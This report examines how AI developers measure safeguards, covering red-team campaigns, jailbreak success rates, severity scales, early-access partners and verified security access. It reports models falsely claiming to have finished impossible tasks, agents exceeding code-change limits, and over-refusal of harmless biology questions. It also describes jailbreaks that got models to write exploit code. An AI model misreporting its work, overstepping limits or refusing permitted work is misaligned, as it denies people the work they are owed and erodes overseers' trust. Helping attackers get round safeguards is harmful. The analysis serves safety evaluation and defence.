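After launch, a developer can estimate its false alarms by reading a sample of the requests it blocked. Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the hypothetical example, 17 harmful requests are hidden among about 953,000 that the safeguards allowed. A reviewer who read a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing any of the harmful ones.

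Account history makes the search easier. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 people who each make 20, and five of them make all the harmful ones. If OpenAI reviewed every account with at least five blocked requests, it would almost certainly catch all five attackers. The review would also include about 100 legitimate users, which is still few enough accounts for people to read.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are spread at random, but they won't be. A virologist asks about viruses all day, so the filter may block her repeatedly, while someone with a reliable jailbreak may never trigger it. An attacker can also split the work among several accounts. Account history still helps against a person who keeps probing, which is the pattern OpenAI expects in biology, but it helps less if a single answer is enough to do harm.

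Developers can review conversations later only if they are stored. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on its most capable class of models to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. With Fable 5.1, it is moving to a system in which business customers keep the data in storage they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic less to review.

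### Scientists and defenders who get blocked

The clearest evidence of over-refusal came from Fable 5's first weeks. The website AIChief reports that the model wouldn't define mitochondria, explain how mRNA vaccines work or say what causes hay fever, though it did answer "what is DNA". Opus 4.8 usually answered accurately instead. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, which is more disruptive than a single unanswered question.

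These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's own statistics would not have shown the problem. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 on the API, using harmless questions from 16 areas of its usage policy. It ran the test with the fallback on, so a biology question that Opus 4.8 answered would presumably have counted as a success. A developer that uses fallbacks should report them separately from refusals.

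Anthropic replied that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June and narrowed the biology filter on 7 August, so programmers, lawyers and other users got the model about two months earlier than if the launch had waited for the narrower filter. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first. Launching early was a reasonable choice for most people, because blocked questions still went to a good model.

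Anthropic had a weaker case for a safeguard that users couldn't see. At launch, it made Fable 5 give less effective help with requests to develop frontier AI models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded on his blog that the company apologised after an outcry and switched to visible fallbacks. Users can't report a false alarm if they don't know that a filter has changed an answer, so hidden safeguards also deprive the developer of the evidence it needs to improve them.

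The restrictions on security workers are mostly deliberate. A defender who finds a possible flaw often writes a small exploit to check that it is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed only 2.4% of such tasks, down from 5% for Sol. It completed 7.4% of tasks in which security staff stage attacks on their own systems. OpenAI aims to let verified defenders do this work safely, and it concedes that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

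A filter can also react to something the user didn't write. On Opus 5, the checks cover files, search results and the output of connected tools, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a defender who asks for help with a suspicious file may trigger a fallback because of what the attacker put in the file.

Professional biologists have waited longest for a model they can use in their work. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development, and it pointed to verified access as the solution. A false-alarm rate averaged over all users can hide this problem, because people with everyday questions greatly outnumber virologists. Developers should publish separate false-alarm rates for working scientists and security staff, whose legitimate requests most resemble an attacker's.

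## Attacking the safeguards before others do

A fixed set of harmful requests shows how safeguards respond to people who ask directly. Someone who wants to do harm won't stop at the first refusal, so a developer also needs people and programs that keep trying until they get past the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on direct requests and resistance to attack as separate properties. It grades the same kinds of request in the same way with and without an attack, and calls the drop in safety under attack the Resilience Gap. Two models can do equally well on direct requests and still differ greatly in how easily someone can break their safeguards.

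### Planning a campaign

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the payroll thief could get its model to write a working attack. A red-team campaign to find out would have seven steps:

1. Fix the forbidden outcomes. The developer lists the requests that the safeguards must stop and writes rules for what counts as a harmful answer. If it leaves the rules until later, it can decide that an embarrassing answer wasn't really harmful.
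2. Choose the attackers. Each kind misses things that another would find, so a serious campaign uses several.
3. Decide what the attackers may see. An ordinary user sees only an answer or a refusal. Testers may also learn which safeguard stopped them, or read the model's written reasoning.
4. Set the time and budget, and keep a record of both. A campaign that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless readers know how hard the attackers tried.
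5. Reproduce each finding. Testers hand over the full record of the attack, and staff rerun it several times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.
6. Repair the weakness. Blocking the exact wording of an attack is quick, but the attacker can reword it. A broader repair is harder to get round and will probably block more legitimate requests.
7. Test again. Staff rerun the old attack and variations on it. The original attackers then try to break the repaired version, in the configuration that the public will use.

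| Attackers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Can see everything and test every version | May share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards |
| Contracted specialists | Know the field, and learn a developer's systems over several releases | Look mainly for what the contract asks for |
| Government institutes | Highly skilled, with no product to sell | Depend on the developer for access |
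| Automated attackers | Can try far more attacks than people can | May keep searching close to methods that are already known |
| Public bounties | Attract many people with different ideas | Uneven skill and effort |

A developer can withdraw the access that government institutes depend on. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported such a case in September 2026.

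### What different attackers find

Anthropic's public bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. According to SC Media, it produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. The attempts averaged one for every 36 seconds of work, so many were probably automated or small changes to earlier ones.

UK AISI seems to have got further in much less time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a campaign was, and hours of expert work are a better but still rough one.

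Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This fits with UK AISI's result if the institute's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but CNAS doesn't say how many kinds it worked on.

Testers define "universal" differently. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) use a less strict definition, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release.

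In July 2026, they tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known methods and 500 assembled by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
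| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The differences between companies also matter for public safety, because an attacker who fails against one model can try another.

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the model whose cyber safeguards UK AISI had broken in April. They chose their attacks in advance and did not adjust them to the model's responses. OpenAI may also have strengthened the safeguards between April and July. A model that passes this test resists common attacks that need few resources, which two of the four models in the table failed to do. It may still fail against a skilled person who adapts their attacks.

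### An unfinished repair

UK AISI developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error kept the institute from verifying the final version, which left the last of the seven steps incomplete.

OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external campaigns. This result can't replace UK AISI's check, because OpenAI reports the institute's work separately from those campaigns.

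In the biology campaigns, persistent experts got the model itself to give harmful answers. OpenAI's reasoning monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and the full set of safeguards blocked them at launch. A developer should report results for both the model alone and the full safeguards, since the safeguards depend on a monitor that an attacker may also learn to fool.

OpenAI should have sent UK AISI a corrected version before launch. Rerunning a known attack takes much less time than finding it, and a few more days would have let the institute look for a way around the fix. A short delay would have been a minor inconvenience to users compared with the release of a model whose safeguards had failed their hardest known test.

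Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworked version. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the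 next day.

### Inside access and automated search

OpenAI let its internal red-teamers read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and the company's private safeguard policies. When the model refuses a request, a red-teamer who can read its reasoning may see which part raised suspicion and change that part next time, while an outsider has to guess what caused the refusal.

When testers with inside access fail to break a safeguard, the result is more reassuring because an outsider would have had less to work with. A successful attack is harder to interpret, since an outsider might never have found the weakness. Developers should fix it anyway, because attackers have much longer to search than testers do.

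OpenAI used automated testing to rerun old jailbreaks on Astra, try systematic variations on them, and search for new ones. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against the new jailbreaks and was still testing those protections when it published the system card.

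One measured portion of this work used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. This unit converts time on other chips into time on an A100, an Nvidia chip for AI computing. A thousand A100s would need a little over eight days to do the same work. The estimate covers only the computing that Astra used to respond, not the computing used by the models that wrote the attacks.

This was a large effort, but the figure doesn't measure how many different weaknesses it explored. A program can spend thousands of hours on attacks that all fail for the same reason. OpenAI points out that better attacking models find more with the same computing power. A more useful report would say how many distinct methods the search found and how quickly new ones were still appearing when it ended, because a search that is still finding new methods has probably missed others.

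### What "none found" means

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards. They had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which is less than its own staff had but more than the public gets. When an attack failed, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked it. They had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they already knew the company's policies and systems.

None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI applies the criteria in two stages:

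- Coverage gain is how much forbidden behaviour the attack unlocks, judged against OpenAI's policies.
- Capability degradation is how much worse the model performs while the attack is working. OpenAI measures this only if the attack has shown a coverage gain.

The second criterion is sensible because some attacks weaken the model's abilities as well as its safeguards. An attacker gains little from a jailbroken model if the exploits it writes don't work. For cybersecurity, OpenAI first tries the jailbreak on part of ExploitBench, then runs the full test to measure how much of the model's ability remains.

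But "none" refers only to jailbreaks that met the criteria. The testers may have found narrow jailbreaks, or broad ones that made Astra much weaker, and OpenAI could still truthfully report that none qualified. OpenAI doesn't publish how broadly a jailbreak must work or how much ability the model must keep. ExploitBench measures attacks on known flaws in one browser component, so it could miss a jailbreak that mainly helps with something else, such as stealing passwords.

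OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks during a testing programme in which the four organisations reported none that qualified. OpenAI doesn't say whether its finds met the same criteria. Its staff also had more access and a great deal of computing power, so the difference may have several causes. Still, the four organisations' result doesn't show that Astra had no jailbreaks. Developers should publish the cut-offs and the number of findings at each level of severity, including findings that didn't qualify.

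### One attempt and ten attempts

Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed test of cyber jailbreaks. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of failing, the probability that Astra would survive ten of them is:

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

An attacker with ten attempts would therefore succeed more often than not. On severe biology requests, Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks, which by the same calculation gives it about an 83% chance of refusing all ten attempts. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to refuse about 99% of the attacks.

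Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, while one who keeps sending slight variations on a bad idea will keep failing. If 915 of 1,000 prompts never work and the other 85 always do, the average block rate is still 91.5%, but an attacker who gets hold of one of the 85 will succeed every time, and one who repeats any of the others never will. Repeated failures can also lead the developer to restrict or ban the account.

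The 91.5% figure also measures Astra without the monitors that protect it in ordinary use. An attack that succeeded in this test might have failed against the full system, so neither 91.5% nor 41% is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

OpenAI has a more realistic test in which an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts to its answers. The attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test. Results at several values of *n* are more useful than a single-attempt rate because they show how quickly protection weakens as the attacker keeps trying.

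### Why the newer model usually wins

OpenAI's fixed test makes Astra's improvement look enormous:

| Fixed jailbreak test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

*Share of attacks refused.*

OpenAI had attacking models write these prompts to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that this is why the older models score so low. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will score 0% on them and the second will score 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

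Astra had another advantage because OpenAI had trained it to resist some of the same attacking models. To see whether that resistance carried over to other attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. This is a good precaution against memorised defences, but those prompts were still written to break older models.

Astra is probably much more robust than Sol, since it also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers, but the fixed test can't show by how much. A fairer comparison would give new attackers equal time with each model and train neither model on their methods.

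In Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5, the attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic reports that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones. Some of the improvement came from stricter filters, which also block more harmless requests than those of earlier models.

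### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

When Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic called the result a potential narrow jailbreak, but the US government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. They had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

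| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work on? | One method works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack? | It works almost immediately, with little skill at using AI |
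| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

Adding the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to repair, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. SecurityBrief UK describes one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

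Adding the scores can understate the danger of a jailbreak that few people know about. If only one trusted researcher knows a jailbreak that gives experts a great deal of help, it scores zero for discoverability, even though a criminal could find the same method the next day. Reviewers can reduce this problem by using their power to raise the rating.

The scale measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

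This is a sensible way to decide which repair is most urgent, but it has the problem that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline was meant to avoid. If several companies' models improve together, jailbreaking any one of them may seem to add little, even as attackers gain a lot from all of them.

The Amazon case shows how much a jailbreak's score depends on the comparison with other models. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. An official who doubted Anthropic's tests could score it differently on the same scale.

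CNAS proposes a similar scale that also includes what it calls depth. A jailbreak that works in one exchange is less serious than one that keeps working through a long task, because real attacks have many steps. For agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) suggests grading the worst action the model took instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. In its experiments, one defence had an attack success rate of zero even though the agent had leaked something outside its permitted scope.

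OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system, according to *Path to Astra*. A shared scale would make results easier to compare, but someone still has to apply it and make sure the problems are fixed. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outside researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In his experience, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

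CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate them. In the Amazon case, the agencies could have used such a process to check Anthropic's central claim, that weaker models could do the same things, before the government decided whether to restrict the model.

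## What early-access partners can reveal

Early-access partners use an unreleased model for their own work and tell the developer how it performs. Because they are using the model rather than trying to break it, they learn things that red-teamers rarely do, such as whether it finishes a long job and how often its safeguards interfere with their work.

### Who gets a model early, and why

Developers give outsiders a model before general release for different reasons, and the reason determines what the results can show.

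| Outsider | Purpose | Usual version | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, such as SecureBio | Look for danger | Filters off or refusals reduced | What the model could do in the wrong hands |
| Early-access partner, such as the coding company Cursor | Try ordinary work | Ideally, the one the public will get | How useful the model is, and where it fails or refuses |
| Verified user, such as a hospital's security team | Do work that the public version blocks | Some restrictions lifted | Whether the extra abilities help defenders |

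One organisation may fill more than one role. For example, a security company could evaluate a model's hacking ability and then use the model to repair customers' software. Its reports need to state which version it used, because a team working with the restrictions lifted can't tell the developer how often the standard filters would have blocked its work.

### Running a useful programme

Take a payroll company that receives a model three weeks before launch. Its experience will be much more useful if the developer has planned how to collect it:

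1. Choose varied partners. Software companies are easy to recruit, but biologists, nurses and security staff make more of the legitimate requests that look dangerous. Partners should also use different products. If GPT-6 Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, OpenAI says, the task stops. Only partners using the API would discover what that does to a job left running overnight.
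2. Agree on data handling. Payroll records include people's salaries, so the company needs to know who can read its sessions, how long the developer will keep them and whether they will become training data. If the developer can't see the sessions at all, the company may have to reproduce faults with invented employees.
3. Record every task, including the successes, along with the checkpoint and safeguards in use. Ten failures in 50 tasks and ten in 5,000 call for different responses.
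4. Separate safety reports from product requests. If an agent changes an employee's bank details without permission, the report should reach someone who can stop the rollout that day. A request for better charts can wait.
5. Decide in advance which reports will delay the launch. One confirmed unauthorised action might be enough, while false alarms might count only above a set rate.
6. Tell partners what has changed, and have them repeat the tasks that failed.

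Partners also have to check the model's work. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. A partner who relied on the model's own account would record those failures as successes.

OpenAI and Google document only parts of this process. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published the approximate number of partners, some of their names and some of their praise. It also describes an arrangement in which API customers who do a lot of security work either preserve content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk or share threat intelligence. OpenAI doesn't say whether early-access partners had similar terms.

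Google describes who gets access more clearly than how it uses their reports. Its Fairwind programme for security partners vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and bans reselling or sharing that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) mentions phased launches with testing for particular audiences. Neither source specifies which partner reports would delay a launch.

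### What GPT-5.5's partners reported

OpenAI's system card mentions the nearly 200 partners once, in its introduction. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chose them, how many tasks they tried or what they found, so a reader can't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

The launch announcement has more detail, all of it favourable. The most informative example comes from Dan Shipper, who runs the publication Every. He had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. To test GPT-5.5, he gave it the broken version to see whether it would produce the same kind of rewrite. It did, and GPT-5.4 didn't. The test covered only one task, but it was well designed because Shipper used a real problem, already knew a good answer and compared the model with its predecessor.

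Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), published on launch day, gives a more mixed picture. On Every's own test, which involved rewriting a badly built program, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 on its best run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored in the low 30s, and senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. GPT-5.5 did best when it followed a plan written by Opus 4.7. Of the five staff members who gave verdicts, Shipper, the one OpenAI quoted, and two others moved much of their work to the new model. Another kept Opus as his main model, and the fifth thought GPT-5.5 was weak at starting products from scratch.

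In *My GPT-5.5 Review*, dated a week before launch, Shumer (2026) found the model excellent at engineering but disliked GPT-5.5 Pro's writing. Pro often put each sentence on its own line. It also included Shumer's private reasoning about how to phrase a document in the document itself. He reported the writing problem to OpenAI, but neither his review nor OpenAI's announcement says whether the company fixed it.

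According to OpenAI's announcement, testers found Pro's answers much more comprehensive and better structured than those of GPT-5.4 Pro. Shumer thought Pro was sometimes less thorough than earlier versions. He may have been in a small minority, but readers can't know without a count of the testers' opinions.

After Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a security initiative built around Claude Mythos Preview, Shumer also tried GPT-5.5 on security work, and it found real flaws that earlier GPT models and Opus had missed. He doesn't mention any refusals, although OpenAI warned customers at launch that its stricter cyber filters might annoy them. Perhaps his requests were clearly legitimate, or he had a version without the final filters. Readers could have learned much more from the lack of reported refusals if there were a record of the safeguards in use.

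### Allowing for bias

Partners are rarely a fair sample of future users. Google has sought "power users" to test features of its Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. Such people can describe faults well, but they are also skilled at working around them. Shumer gives a model clear goals and strict constraints and checks the results. Someone who types one vague sentence may have a much worse experience.

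Many partners also have a commercial interest in the launch. Cursor sells a coding tool that uses OpenAI's models. An Nvidia executive who endorsed GPT-5.5 mentioned that it runs on Nvidia's systems. Every sells subscriptions and AI training, and early access helps it publish a review on launch day. These interests don't make the partners' reports dishonest, but a company that depends on early access has a reason to complain privately, and may have to if its agreement requires confidentiality.

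Press coverage can hide these differences. Help Net Security's article on GPT-5.5 put praise from Cursor's chief executive beside Irregular's findings, under a heading about what tests had revealed. Irregular had run a structured evaluation, while Cursor's chief executive was giving a customer's opinion.

These biases mostly make the model look better, so complaints deserve more weight than praise. A partner with reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI has little to gain by inventing a fault. Even one complaint is useful if the developer can reproduce the fault, because that shows it is real regardless of how the partner was chosen. Praise from the same partner can't show how often the model works for other people. To estimate that, a developer could choose some partners at random from a waiting list and publish how many of them had problems.

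### What a clean record can show

Partners are well placed to find common problems such as over-refusal. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7% of benign biology requests. If a biologist's everyday requests were blocked at the same rate, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of her first 63 was blocked.

Rare failures are much harder to find. If a model fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

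(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 200 partners each ran 100 tasks and nobody saw a failure, *n* would be 20,000, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. At that rate, if the public ran a million similar tasks a day, about 150 would fail. The 100 tasks per partner are hypothetical, because OpenAI doesn't say how many each partner ran.

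Even this bound is too optimistic if the tasks aren't independent. A law firm's 100 contract reviews resemble one another, so if the first goes well, the rest probably will too. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per partner and ρ measures how similar one partner's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Applying the rule of three to the corrected number gives a rough bound:

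| Similarity of each partner's results (ρ) | Equivalent independent tasks | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.1 | About 1,800 | About 1 in 600 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 in 67 |

At the same number of tasks, a programme with many different partners therefore provides better evidence than one with a few heavy users.

People also overlook failures. If partners notice and report only half of them, the bound for 20,000 independent tasks doubles to about 1 in 3,300. Automated review of their sessions could help. OpenAI has tried something similar by having GPT-5.5 continue its staff's coding sessions in a simulated environment while a monitor graded the model's actions. Serious misbehaviour appeared at a rate of 0.01%, the same as for GPT-5.4. The review also found milder faults, such as ignoring limits on which code to change and taking action when the user had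 only asked a question. At the same 0.01% rate, 20,000 partner tasks would contain about two serious cases, which busy people could easily miss.

However many ordinary tasks early-access partners run, they can't show how a model responds to kinds of users who aren't among them. None of the 200 partners is trying to steal payroll data, so their clean record doesn't show how the model responds to a thief. Some of OpenAI's test jailbreaks got past Astra's own refusals, a weakness that contract reviews would never have exposed.

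### Widening access in stages

A staged release can continue the partner programme with more people. Increasing the number of clean tasks from 20,000 to two million would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 6,700 to about 1 in 670,000, provided the developer tracks failures and the tasks remain independent and representative. The developer can also fix a fault or withdraw the model while relatively few people depend on it.

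Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model to selected security partners, while thousands of its own employees were already using it. Tulsee Doshi, who leads work on the Gemini models, told CNBC that starting this way "gives us more confidence" and gets the model to defenders quickly, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Schenck (2026) writes in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough.

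About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's claim that Argon had increased code submissions by the company's AI agents by more than 35% and reduced rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change, by nearly a third. Rollbacks are a useful measure because they capture failures as well as successes. But the article doesn't mention any faults that outside testers found or any changes that Google made in response. Two weeks of use by defenders can show whether Argon repairs software well, but not how often it blocks legitimate requests from other users, such as chemistry teachers.

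Partner testing doesn't always lead to a quick launch. *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (9to5Google, 2026) reported that Google missed a planned June launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro and was testing the model with partners in July. Google's flagship was still unreleased on 3 September, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Neither article says whether partners' reports contributed to the delay.

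OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. It expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including in long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Partners in unrelated fields can therefore help reveal problems with the safeguards, even when the main danger is hacking. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 wouldn't define mitochondria, which a few schoolteachers could have discovered with a day of early access.

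### The Cyber Frontier Risk Council

OpenAI gives a better account of the advice it received on cyber safeguards. It announced a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a plan to have experienced defenders advise the company on the boundary between useful capability and misuse, first in cybersecurity and later in other fields.

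For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked the council's advisers where its safeguards might block legitimate defensive work. They recommended letting ordinary users do many kinds of authorised research, such as reproducing a crash, checking that a repair works or detecting an attack, as long as the work involves their own systems, open-source software or a laboratory and the output serves defence. The advisers thought some advanced work might be too sensitive for general release but still important for verified defenders, the owners of affected systems and emergency response teams.

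OpenAI says this advice informed the design of its safeguards. Readers therefore know what OpenAI asked, what the advisers answered and broadly how OpenAI used the answer, but not who the advisers were, whether they had tried GPT-5.5 or which rules changed. Publishing one rule as it stood before and after the advice would show the advice's effect without helping attackers much.

The condition on output is easier to enforce because a monitor can read the model's answer and block a working exploit. This doesn't stop all misuse, since reproducing a crash can also be an attacker's first step. The condition on ownership is harder to enforce because the payroll thief can claim to own the company's software, and anyone can download open-source code. A developer that wants to rely on ownership therefore has to check who the user is and what they are authorised to test.

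## Giving verified users more than the public gets

A payroll company's security engineer and a thief can send the same request, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them. A developer with one set of rules for everyone must therefore refuse both or help both. Trusted access programmes collect evidence that the text doesn't provide about who is asking and why, and give verified users capabilities that the public doesn't get.

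In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people want help writing exploits, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are criminals. If a verification programme admits 80% of the defenders and 2% of the criminals, 7,920 defenders get help, but so do 2 criminals, and 1,980 defenders are turned away.

| Rule | Defenders helped | Criminals helped |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the work for everyone | 9,900 | 100 |
| Block it for everyone | 0 | 0 |
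| Allow it for verified users only | 7,920 | 2 |

Verification keeps out 98 of the 100 criminals, but also a fifth of the defenders. The two criminals who get in are probably better funded or better at deception than the rest, and each can make thousands of requests.

### What an applicant has to prove

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for verified security work. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

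| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

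Identity is easier to check. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

A user's purpose is harder to verify. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a year of business registration, two certified testers, and either a redacted report or a client reference. This evidence shows that the firm does real security work, but Anthropic mostly has to trust that the firm will have permission for each future test.

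By default, approval covers only the applicant's own work, because nobody has verified the applicant's customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers to clients. OpenAI bars customers and other outsiders from using a member's access and runs a separate programme for partners.

Anthropic forbids some requests in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose, though the last rule misses people who don't state their purpose.

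Members must normally let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this for its Mythos or Fable models can keep the exemption for internal work, even though they now face weaker filters. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in the upper two tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

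### From three levels to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard safeguards | General use and ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Filters block less defensive work | Reviewing code, sorting flaws by urgency, analysing malicious software, checking repairs |
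| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The model itself refuses less, with stronger checks on the user | Authorised red-teaming and staged break-ins |

OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. It still blocked stealing passwords, hiding from security staff and attacking other people's systems.

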